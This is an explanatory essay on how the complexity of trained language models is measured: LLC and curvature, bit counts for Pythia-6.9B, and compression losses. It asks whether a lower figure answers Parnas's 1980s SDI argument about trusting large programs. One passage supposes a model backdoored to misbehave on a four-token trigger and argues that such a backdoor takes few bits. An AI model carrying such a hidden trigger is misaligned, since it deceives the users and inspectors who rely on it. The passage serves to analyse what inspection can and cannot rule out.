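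To see what λ adds to curvature, they compared each result with the Fisher information, which is the curvature of this KL around the trained weights. When the weights were randomly disturbed by 2.5 percent of their typical size, curvature alone predicted the average change to within 0.04 percent in the median case. Even at the strictest setting where they could check the terms beyond curvature, those terms made up only 0.032 percent of the LLC estimate. So as long as the model keeps making nearly the same predictions, the LLC estimate equals half MacKay's effective dimensionality to within a small fraction of a percent.

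This does not refute the volume law, which describes the limit of very small tolerances. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds almost nothing to the average loss when disturbances are small, so measurements like these cannot easily show whether it contributes a quarter to λ or nothing. But nobody has yet shown, in a model of this size, that λ measures anything about the trained weights that curvature does not.

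The count also did not level off as α decreased. When Ji and colleagues lowered α tenfold, and then tenfold again, the count roughly quadrupled each time, and it grew even faster when they lowered α further. The curvatures span many orders of magnitude with no gap between the steep directions and the flat ones, so the number of constrained directions in this model depends on how small a constraint one chooses to count.

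Even whether the measured curvature rises or falls during training can depend on the choice of units. Ji and colleagues measured the total curvature of one feed-forward block in the twelfth of the model's 16 layers. When they scaled the disturbances to the weights' final size, the curvature fell from 1.07 to 0.16 during training. When they scaled them to the weights' size at each point in training, it rose from 0.03 to 0.16. The estimates of λ that researchers can make depend on units, although the true λ does not.

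The measurements are more useful for comparing parts of a network than for giving the whole network a number. At the end of training, removing components with higher LLC estimates tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on the bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Across training, the estimates followed changes in a component's importance fairly well for the 118 components outside the bracket mechanism (correlation 0.47), but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). The components inside it seem to have become more important mainly by acting more strongly in directions that the loss already constrained. This does not change a count of constrained directions, just as multiplying w² by 1,000 does not change its λ.

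Redundancy also shows up weakly in the measurements. The eight attention heads in the first layer partly duplicate one another, and removing all of them does far more harm than would be expected from removing each one separately. Their joint LLC estimate was 5.8 percent lower than the sum of their separate estimates. The loss (u + v)² is an extreme case of the same effect. Each parameter has a λ of 1/2 when the other is fixed, and the two together also have a λ of 1/2.

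The wide-ranging SGLD estimates contain some information about training. They had a correlation of 0.46 with how clearly the model represented the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket, while none of the measurements close to the trained weights tracked this. But what they measure involves weights at which the model no longer makes the same predictions, so it is not the λ of the volume law.

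## Why the measures disagree about the same network

For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the measures in the table give totals between about 8,000 bits and 110 gigabits (110 billion bits). According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the model was trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. Only the first and last rows are based on this model's own weights. The others use a formula fitted to the Pythia family or apply a per-parameter figure from other networks.

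| Measure | Bits per parameter | Gigabits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as stored, at 16 bits each | 16 | 110 | this model |
| The same weights after lossless coding | 10–12 | 69–83 | carried over from Qwen3 and Gemma3 models (Xu) |
| Half the weights pruned, the rest at 16 bits, plus the mask | 9 | 62 | carried over from Llama-2-7B |
| Area above the final training loss | 7 | 50 | calculated from a fit to the Pythia family |
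| Storage ceiling | 3.6 | 25 | carried over from models of up to 20 million parameters (Morris and colleagues) |
| Rounded weights, loss up by 0.5 nats | 2.7 | 18 | calculated from a fit to the Pythia family |
| Requential code | about 1 | about 7 | carried over from smaller models |
| λ log₂ n, with λ = 300 | 0.000001 | 0.000008 | typical estimate for Pythia models, including this one (Urdshals and colleagues) |

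Some of these figures are less certain than others. Xu's range applies to weights in bfloat16, and a 16-bit format with a longer mantissa would compress less. Urdshals and colleagues found the coarsest acceptable rounding grid for this model, but published it only as a curve on a graph. The 2.7-bit figure instead comes from Ouyang and colleagues' formula for rounding damage, with 300 billion training tokens. The storage ceiling comes from networks at least 300 times smaller than this one. Checking it would require training this architecture on well over 35 million random 704-bit sequences, because 35 million should be enough to fill it.

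The storage ceiling is larger than the rounded model, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because nobody knows how full Pythia-6.9B is. If it were full, rounding it to 18 gigabits would have to destroy some of what it had stored. Researchers could measure how full it is by training it further on invented facts and counting how many it learns before it starts to forget old ones.

The last row is so low mainly because it omits the constant in the code length and because its sampler moved the weights too far. Researchers could settle how much the constant matters by using a small network with a few thousand parameters. They could tighten the error tolerance in small steps and record what share of the acceptable weight settings remains acceptable after each step. Multiplying these shares gives the volume of acceptable settings, and so the full code length, including the constant.

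The remaining differences between the measures come largely from choices about how much error to accept, what to assume the receiver of the description already has, and which inputs to test.

### How much worse the copy may be

The rounded model's perplexity is higher by a factor of 1.65, so it is the same network only in a loose sense. The increase may also be uneven across tokens. An average tolerance of 0.5 nats would allow one token in twenty to become 10 nats worse if the others stayed the same.

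Ouyang and colleagues' formula implies that a stricter standard requires more bits per weight. At a tolerance of 0.05 nats, which allows perplexity to rise by 5 percent, Pythia-6.9B needs about 4 bits per weight, or 28 gigabits. That is more than the storage ceiling, so the order of the two rows reverses. At 0.005 nats it needs about 6 bits per weight, or 42 gigabits, although this estimate extends the formula beyond the 2, 3 and 4 bits it was fitted to.

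One way to choose the tolerance is to minimize the combined length of the weights and the data encoded with them, following the minimum description length principle. Over 300 billion training tokens, an extra 0.5 nats per token adds about 216 gigabits to the data's description. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 2.7 saves only 92 gigabits, so the total gets longer. The same formula, again used slightly beyond its range, puts the shortest total at about 5 bits per weight. The weights then take 35 gigabits and the loss rises by about 0.015 nats, a tolerance more than thirty times stricter than the one in the table. With less data to encode, the best tolerance would be looser.

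Tolerance matters less where the loss climbs steeply. *Float8@2bits* (2026) gives results for a compressed model that has roughly 70 billion parameters, judging by its file sizes. Its perplexity on web text was 6.47 at 2.1 bits per weight, 8.43 at 1.7 and 690 at 1.3. Going from 2.1 to 1.7 bits raised the loss by about 0.26 nats, and going from 1.7 to 1.3 raised it by another 4.4. Any tolerance between 0.3 and 4 nats above the loss of the 2.1-bit version therefore gives an answer between 1.3 and 1.7 bits.

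To isolate the effect of tolerance, researchers could prune, round and factor Pythia-6.9B at the same tolerances, say 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 nats, and count all the bits each method needs, including masks and scales. Any remaining differences in bit count at equal loss would come from the methods.

### What the receiver already has

The length of a description depends on what the receiver already knows. Even the 110-gigabit file is useless to someone who doesn't know the architecture, which determines where each number goes. Urdshals and colleagues' code also requires the receiver to know the architecture, and the same behaviour could need a much longer code under a different one.

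A requential code also assumes that the receiver has the training program and the random seed for the starting weights. If the receiver has the training data too, a recipe of a few million bits is enough to reproduce the network. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so describing a second Pythia model to that receiver takes little more than its layer sizes and training settings.

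A full description of a trained network has to include the weights it started from. Random starting weights add only the seed that generated them, but pretrained weights, such as those to which RoBERTa's 200-number update is applied, can make up nearly all of the description.

Which of these things a receiver ought to have depends on who wants the description and why, so no experiment can decide it. Someone who copies a model to another computer, for example, can't assume that the training data are already there. But an experiment could measure how many bits each assumption saves. Researchers could calculate the requential code for a 6.9-billion-parameter student twice, once starting from random weights and once starting from a smaller trained network enlarged to the same shape. The difference in length would be the number of bits that the larger network shares with the smaller one, presumably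 including most of its grammar and common vocabulary.

### Which inputs count

Engineers usually check compressed models on ordinary web text and short multiple-choice tests. The main objection to the redundancy view is that weights that make no difference there may matter on rarer inputs. Such losses may barely change an average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an obscure fact. If a network forgets all those facts and its loss on each of those tokens rises by 10 nats, its average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. Gains can also cancel losses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites work by Dutta and others in which compression changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while accuracy stayed similar.

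The objection goes back to 2019, when Hooker and others found that pruned and quantized image classifiers were about as accurate as the originals but diverged considerably from them on a narrow, underrepresented set of examples. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak recount this finding in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026).

Singh and colleagues looked for the same effect in the vocabulary of language models. They asked 27 quantized models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, to use each of 429 rare English words in a sentence and to define it. At about 2.6 bits per weight, some models stopped working. Among those that still worked, the models below 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67 percent of their score on definitions, while most of those above 3 billion kept nearly all of it. Small models also lost more on rare words than on 100 common control words in all eight cases tested, and the difference was significant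 in six.

One model with about a billion parameters correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song when its weights were stored at 16 bits each. At 2.6 bits per weight, its answer was that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but it still used the word in fluent sentences, including one about taking a dirge through Europe.

Perplexity indicated little about how bad the damage was. It rose by similar amounts in two of the models, 44.7 and 47.6 percent (about 0.37 and 0.39 nats per token), but the first lost 3.6 percent of its definitions and the second lost 43.6 percent. Under a tolerance of 0.5 nats, both would count as the same network as before.

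### Do rare facts go first?

Wang and Bagci (2026) studied what compression removes in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including random noise, pruning and rounding, and tested them on sixteen kinds of short question. They registered their main predictions in advance. They measured how rare a fact was by counting how often the answer occurs in a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, and considered only questions the intact model had answered correctly.

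Rare answers tended to disappear first. The median rank correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions. For capital cities, frequency meant how often the country and its capital occur together. When the answer was a code that the model could copy from the prompt, the correlation was only 0.08, which suggests that the effect concerns stored knowledge. Largely the same facts survived random damage and pruning, with correlations of about 0.7. So which facts are fragile depends heavily on the trained network and less on the compression method.

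Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They applied eleven compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and sorted factual questions by how well known their subjects were. The compressed models still did best on famous subjects, but lost a larger proportion of their correct answers on those than on obscure ones. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a similar result for features inside networks, in which those that rarely respond survived pruning better than common ones.

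Wang and Bagci have a plausible explanation for the conflicting results on facts. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by how famous the subject was, but whether a fact survives compression seems to depend on how common the answer is. In questions about capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival even with the country's frequency held constant, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. The country's frequency predicted almost nothing once the capital's was held constant. Wu and colleagues also included questions whose answers the intact model did not reliably know. A model that answers "politician" whenever it is asked for an obscure person's occupation will sometimes be right, and compression is unlikely to change that habit.

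Wang and Bagci tested frequency on only two kinds of question, so their explanation still needs a direct test. One could take Wu and colleagues' questions, keep those that the intact model answers correctly in several different wordings, and sort them by the frequency of the answer and the fame of the subject. If questions about famous subjects still lost more accuracy when the answers were equally frequent, their explanation would be wrong.

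### Languages, long texts and reasoning

Compression also tends to do more harm in languages other than English. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded two models with about 3 billion parameters to 3 bits, and their perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found large differences between languages even at 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell by 0.3 points for translation into English from French and 1.5 from Japanese, but by 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam.

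Automatic tests may understate such losses. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and others in which performance in Japanese dropped 1.7 percent on automatic benchmarks but 16 percent in human evaluations.

The damage from rounding depends partly on the sample text that many methods use to estimate which errors matter. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared samples in several languages for Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits per weight. A multilingual sample gave the lowest average perplexity across ten languages. The choice of sample therefore changed which abilities the model kept, even though the number of bits stayed the same.

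Quantization can also hurt performance on long texts. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 9,700 examples, many of them longer than 64,000 tokens. Some tasks required finding a short item hidden in a long passage. The 8-bit versions lost less than one percentage point on average. The 4-bit versions lost up to 23 points on average on passages of 128,000 tokens, and in some cases retrieval fell up to five times as much in other languages as in English.

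These averages don't show how much models differ. On multilingual retrieval, one common 4-bit format lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5-72B's by 0.6. The two models have almost the same number of parameters and were tested at the same number of bits per weight, so no general figure for "bits needed per parameter" can be right for both.

Compression seems to harm multi-step reasoning more than recall, but the size of the difference is hard to determine. *UniComp* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B kept 84 percent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 percent on reasoning tests after pruning with Wanda. Quantized versions kept over 97 percent of their knowledge scores. *ACE-Compression* (2026) also found that quantization harms broad exam knowledge less than many finer abilities.

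Guessing accounts for part of that gap. On a test with four options, a model that falls from 65 percent to 54.6 percent keeps 84 percent of its score but only 74 percent of its margin over chance. Guessing doesn't raise scores this way when the model writes out its own solutions. Wang and Bagci recalculated thirteen published rankings of which abilities are most fragile. After they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same answer format, the differences between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of the rankings.

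Reasoning did show some fragility. Each extra number in an addition problem made performance on it easier to damage, in all 20 testable combinations of model and damage. On longer tasks, including reasoning written out step by step, the order of failure was much less predictable, and pruning made such reasoning more fragile. Measuring the effect of the written steps themselves would require testing the same compressed models on the same questions with and without them, and subtracting the score expected from guessing.

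### Behaviour that averages conceal

The evidence on safety-related behaviour is mostly about bias. Wu and colleagues found that a stable overall stereotyping score could hide large shifts in opposite directions for different demographic groups. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hua and others that tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about bias. In that study, up to 21 percent of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Most switches were on questions where the original model had been least certain.

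We would expect this pattern if compression mainly changes close decisions. Refusals of harmful requests may not follow it, because training may have made them much more clear-cut than the answers in a bias test. One could check by measuring how strongly the original model prefers to refuse each of a large set of requests, then seeing whether the refusals that compression removes are the weak ones.

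Users can't rely on a compressed model's confidence to reveal lost knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that models often kept moderate or high confidence in answers that compression had made wrong, and Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy.

### How much redundancy is left

Much of the redundancy view still holds. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 does little harm on almost every kind of input that researchers have tried, though there are exceptions. In Mekala and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B lost 11 points at 8 bits on a test of reasoning about whole novels. Singh and colleagues found no significant loss of rare-word definitions in any model with at least a billion parameters when they used the better of two common 4-bit formats. About half of the stored bits therefore appear unnecessary under a wide range of tests, and for some abilities three-quarters do.

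The claims beyond that are much weaker. The 18-gigabit version of Pythia-6.9B would probably have lost some of its rare knowledge and some of its ability in other languages, and the average loss cannot show how much. A better test would limit individual failures instead of averaging them. Researchers could collect a large pool of questions that the original model answers reliably, find the fewest bits per weight that keep at least 99.9 percent of those answers correct, and then add more obscure questions to the pool. If the number of bits levelled off at 4 or 5, the remaining bits would be redundant even by this stricter test. If it kept rising as the questions got rarer, the weights that looked unused would have been storing the rare material.

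### Whether retraining restores what was lost

Brief retraining reverses some of the losses. After Gong and colleagues removed half the units from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they recovered about a third of the lost accuracy by training a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The training took less than two hours of processor time and one pass over Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 short instructions and answers.

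The retraining data could have restored only a tiny part of the information in the deleted parameters. Rank-16 adapters on every matrix of the full model would contain about 42 million numbers. At 3.4 bits each, the most that Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, these could store about 140 million bits. The deleted parameters had taken up 56 billion bits, 400 times as many. However, this doesn't settle the matter, because a better score on a multiple-choice test may require very little information. The adapter might simply have taught the pruned model how such questions work.

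There is good evidence that some knowledge survives pruning in a form the network cannot easily express. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) followed individual questions through pruning and found many answers that the pruned model could no longer generate but could still pick from a list. Smaller Qwen models more often lost even the ability to recognise the answer.

In an extreme case, Wang and Bagci asked damaged models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate damage, 83 percent of the failed responses broke this format, and 79 percent of those still contained the correct answer. When the models only had to write the answer once, they got 69 percent of the questions they had failed right. Retraining could repair such failures without teaching the models any new facts.

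Thomas's experiment suggests the opposite. He added a small correction for each language to models he had already rounded to 3 bits. This took 0.12 percent more parameters per language and under 20 minutes of training. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70 to 83 percent of the rise in perplexity. On a multilingual exam, they recovered only 17 to 28 percent of the lost accuracy, so the retraining restored fluency far more than knowledge. Language-specific corrections also beat a general correction of the same size by 3 to 9 points on languages very different from English, so the content of the retraining seems to have mattered.

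Invented facts could separate the two explanations, because a network cannot infer them from other text. Researchers could train a network on biographies of imaginary people, prune it until it has forgotten half the birth dates, retrain it on only some of the people, and test it on the forgotten dates of the others. If it recalled those dates, the pruned weights must still have held them. If it did not, much of the recovery in ordinary pruning experiments probably comes from the retraining data, and the description length of a retrained network should include the bits that retraining added.

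## Whether a lower complexity figure makes a network easier to trust

Nearly every measure described so far gives a trained network a lower complexity figure than its file size. Whether this answers the 1980s argument that nobody can trust a very large program depends on how much that argument relied on size.

### What the critics of missile defence rested on size

In March 1983 President Reagan called for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system of sensors, weapons and computers meant to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained that he had just resigned from a government panel on its computing because he believed nobody could build software for it that deserved trust.

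Parnas's most general reason for distrusting software is that it has almost no repetition. Engineers can trust an analog device, such as an amplifier, because continuous functions describe it, so a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Digital computers lack this continuity and have far too many states to test them all. But manufacturers build them from many copies of very small circuits, and they can test one small circuit exhaustively. Parnas observed that hardware design errors usually turn up in the parts that don't repeat. Without that repetition, software can't be tested this way.

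This argument is about design content. It implies that a memory chip with a billion identical cells is much easier to trust than a thousand-line program, even though the chip has far more parts.

Parnas then listed six features of the missile-defence software that made it untrustworthy, and only the last concerns size. It would have to tie together more large programs than anyone had combined before, and experience showed that difficulty grows with size and with the number of connections between parts. The other five would apply to a small program too:

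- Nobody could know the targets and decoys in advance.
- Nobody could predict which computers and communication links would survive an attack.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions.
- A war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time to repair it.
- It would have to meet strict deadlines under an unpredictable load.

He concluded that the system's technical features would make it harder than earlier ones "independent of size".

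The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reviewed the dispute in 1988 and wrote that "Size alone is not a good measure of program difficulty." It cited John Shore's calculation about the pocket calculator program that adds two eight-digit numbers. Trying every possible sum, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years. So even a tiny program can be impossible to test exhaustively. People trust the calculator anyway because addition applies the same rule to every digit.

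The usual figure of ten million lines for the SDI software is about right, but it was only a rough estimate. McCarthy (1985), a founder of artificial intelligence research who defended the project, cited an official study's estimate of 6 to 10 million instructions. OTA reprinted the SDI organisation's own figures from 1987. The first version was estimated to need 5 million lines of space-based software and 3 million lines of ground-based software, and a later version 5 to 10 million and 5 million. If the two parts shared no code, the totals were 8 million and 10 to 15 million. Lines and instructions are different units, since one line of source code can become many machine instructions.

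McCarthy replied to the critics that size proved nothing. He wrote that AT&T's telephone-switching program had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections in the missile-defence program, and that it had worked well from the moment it was switched on. He gave no source for the telephone figures. Even if they are right, the comparison answers only the sixth of Parnas's points. A telephone network handles ordinary calls every day, and its engineers can repair it between failures.

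### The same argument about neural networks

In *Does current AI represent a dead end*, Boiten makes a related case against using large neural networks for anything serious. His argument depends on compositionality, the ability to understand a system from what its parts do and how they fit together. It lets engineers check each part once and then rely on it. In his view, neural networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do, so engineers can test only the whole system, and no feasible number of tests covers more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

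Boiten uses scale in one step of this argument, comparing the enormous effort of automatic training with the small human effort of correcting errors afterwards. Boiten concludes that nobody can be confident the corrections are enough. A more compact description of the weights would not change the ratio between these efforts or create parts that an engineer could check separately.

Neural networks have a more repetitive structure than most software. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, and its layers all follow a few formulas, so an engineer needs to check each formula only once. But each layer has its own weight values, which hold what the network has learned. Testing one layer therefore reveals little about the next, unlike testing one of the identical cells in a memory chip, which reveals a lot about the others.

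A ReLU network is a continuous function of its inputs, so it satisfies Parnas's condition for analog systems. But continuity is useful to an engineer only with a good limit on how steep the function can be. If each of 60 layers can double a small difference in the input, the output can change by 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times that difference.

### Bits against lines of code

If a line of source code takes up 40 bytes, ten million lines take up 0.4 gigabytes. One can compare that size with the size of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

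| Description | Gigabytes | Equivalent lines of code (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits each | 16 | 400 |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 4 | 100 |
| Storage ceiling, 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 | 90 |
| 1 bit per parameter, as in some requential codes | 1 | 25 |
| SDI software | 0.4 | 10 |

Measured by the storage ceiling instead of file size, the network is nine times the size of the SDI program rather than 40 times. This still understates the network's relative size, because source code can be compressed too. If a compression program shrank the code fivefold, the ceiling would be 45 times the size of the compressed code. Compression alone therefore doesn't give someone who distrusts a ten-million-line program a reason to trust the network.

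A better reply is that most of the stored bits are facts, repetition or unused capacity, and only the rest encode mechanisms that interact. Those mechanisms would be no larger than the SDI program only if the other material took up at least eight-ninths of the 3.6 gigabytes.

Even if 99.9 percent of the network's capacity held facts, the remaining 3.6 megabytes would still be as much to check as 90,000 lines of code. Parnas reported that the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and others completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, after roughly 20 person-years of work, nearly half of it on tools.

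### Facts or mechanisms

The split matters because facts are much easier to check. If a table has 10,000 independent entries, an inspector can check each one separately, and a wrong entry does no harm outside its own subject. If 10,000 parts can affect one another, there are about 50 million pairs to check, plus larger groups. OTA describes the same growth in software testing, where joining a component with N states to one with M states produces N × M states. A large store of facts with one lookup method would resemble Parnas's hardware, since an inspector could check the method once and the entries one by one.

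Several findings suggest that facts take up much of the space in language models. At the 2 bits of facts per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, facts could take up more than half of a model's maximum capacity. In Li's results, newer models reason better than older ones of the same size but do not recall many more obscure facts. The extra parameters of a very large model are therefore probably not all used for reasoning.

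None of this measures how many bits the mechanisms need, and other work suggests they need many. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* attributes most of the space to structured knowledge. Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to the weights that specify how features combine, and these combinations are the interactions that are hard to check. The strongly coupled units that Gong and colleagues found in Llama are another example.

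The reply to the size argument requires that models store a great many facts and that an inspector could separate those facts from the mechanisms. The evidence is good for the first claim but poor for the second. Unlike a database, a network has no boundary between its data and its program, and the same weights can serve both.

Researchers could estimate what share of a network's complexity comes from memorised facts by training two networks on the same questions about invented people. One would have to memorise the facts, while the other would receive them in the prompt and learn only how to use them. At equal accuracy, the difference in length between the shortest codes for the two networks would estimate that share. This experiment would be easiest in small models, and the share might differ in large ones.

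### Whether short means legible

A short description helps an inspector because it has fewer parts and leaves less room for arbitrary exceptions. A network that compresses to a million bits cannot contain two million bits of unrelated special cases. When a short rule, such as the one for adding digits, explains all of a system's behaviour, an inspector can be confident about untested inputs.

But a single dangerous exception takes very few bits to specify. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular sequence of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, specifying the sequence takes about 62 bits, and the instruction to misbehave might take a few hundred more. Cutting a complexity estimate from 16 gigabytes to 3.6, or even to one megabyte, doesn't come close to ruling this out, because an inspector would still have to account for almost every bit.

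Extreme compression also makes text harder to read. If earlier bits of a file could predict the next bit better than chance, a compression program could use that prediction to shorten the file. The shortest possible description therefore has no such pattern and looks like random noise. Readable programs contain a lot that a compressor would remove, such as descriptive names, comments and repeated forms. Parnas noticed a similar problem with mathematical descriptions of what a program does, which were often harder to understand than the program itself.

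A description can also be short because it leaves the reader to work everything out. For example, nobody can tell what AlphaZero's strategy is by reading the short recipe that produces it.

So a short description helps when its parts have meanings that an inspector can check, and the number of bits doesn't show whether they do. A longer description can be better for inspection, and one of the clearest examples comes from networks whose developers tried to make them easy to understand.

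### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all their weights at zero. Pruning usually removes weights from a trained network, but these models had to learn under the restriction. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Each unit could therefore connect to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many units.

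The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the nonzero weights between them) that could still do the task when they froze every other unit at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

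The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

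A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Two marks average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

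An inspector wants this kind of knowledge because it identifies a fault before anyone meets it in use. It came from being able to follow the mechanism, not from the number of bits in the description, and a more legible network can take more bits to describe. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and more legible. A larger model, however, needs more bits to record where its nonzero weights are. With 10 million nonzero weights, each location takes about 8.1 bits among a billion positions and about 11.4 bits among 10 billion, which adds about 33 million bits to the description.

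Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser without making it larger also reduces its ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable networks.

The researchers explained three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, for tasks that were also among the easiest. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. The units in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and smaller components left out of the explanation have another 1,217. At nine connections a day, explaining a network with 10 million nonzero weights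 would take more than a million days. Automation could reduce that figure a great deal, but only if someone can check the explanations it produces.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, whereas those in ordinary models mostly cannot. It also treats zeros as trivially interpretable. Counting them would make a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand look over 99.9 percent explained, even though the positions of the zeros are part of the model's design.

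### How far this reaches in large models

To connect their method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translation layers between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect, and both experiments used a four-layer model.

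For much larger models, researchers mostly train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activations into features that are rarely active together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such results on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. A list of features is still far from a description of a mechanism. Gao and colleagues mention one method whose circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Another method, which Ameisen and others applied to commercial models in 2025, gives clean circuits for only one prompt at a time and does not fully explain where attention heads attend.

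A circuit for one prompt can show how a model reached one answer, but it can't support a claim about all other prompts. Barez and colleagues write that researchers' understanding of models risks falling further behind what the models can do as they grow, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Nobody has yet explained a large language model well enough for the explanation to replace testing, whichever figure is used for the model's complexity.

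### What a proof would cost

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range. For ReLU networks, the difficulty comes from units that could be on or off depending on the input within that range. Once a verifier knows the state of every unit, the network is linear and the check is easy. If k units are undecided, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and others proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. They also verified properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had only 300 ReLU units, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check separately.

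Verifiers succeed by showing that most units can't change state within the chosen range of inputs. Suppose a unit receives 3x − y + 1. If x and y stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the sum is between 0.6 and 1.4, so the unit is always on. If they range from −1 to 1, the sum ranges from −3 to 5, and the verifier has to check both states. Proving a property for tiny changes to one input can therefore be feasible in a large network even when proving one for all inputs is infeasible in a much smaller network. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has included the large image network VGG-16, on properties that allow changes to individual pixels, so each proof covers only images close to a particular one.

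Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't necessarily make a network easier to verify. Pruning whole units reduces the number of possible cases, but rounding leaves every unit in place. In 2021 Thomas Henzinger and others proved that exact verification of rounded networks can be PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Rounding turns smooth arithmetic into many small jumps that the verifier has to track exactly.

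A proof also needs a specification. One can state precisely that changing a few pixels must not change a label, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless or truthful answer to an arbitrary question. Parnas made the same objection to proofs about the SDI software, arguing that even if size were no obstacle, there was no trustworthy specification to prove the program against.

Statistical testing gives a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't depend on the number of parameters or bits. If n inputs drawn at random from real use produce no serious failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three million tests without a serious failure would therefore support a rate below one in a million for a network of any size. The precision of a random sample depends on its size, not on the share of possible inputs it covers, so this holds even though Boiten is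 right that the tests cover almost none of them. It also requires future inputs to resemble the tested ones, which is harder to ensure. Nobody could draw a random sample of inputs from a missile war that had never happened, and someone trying to make a language model misbehave doesn't choose inputs at random.
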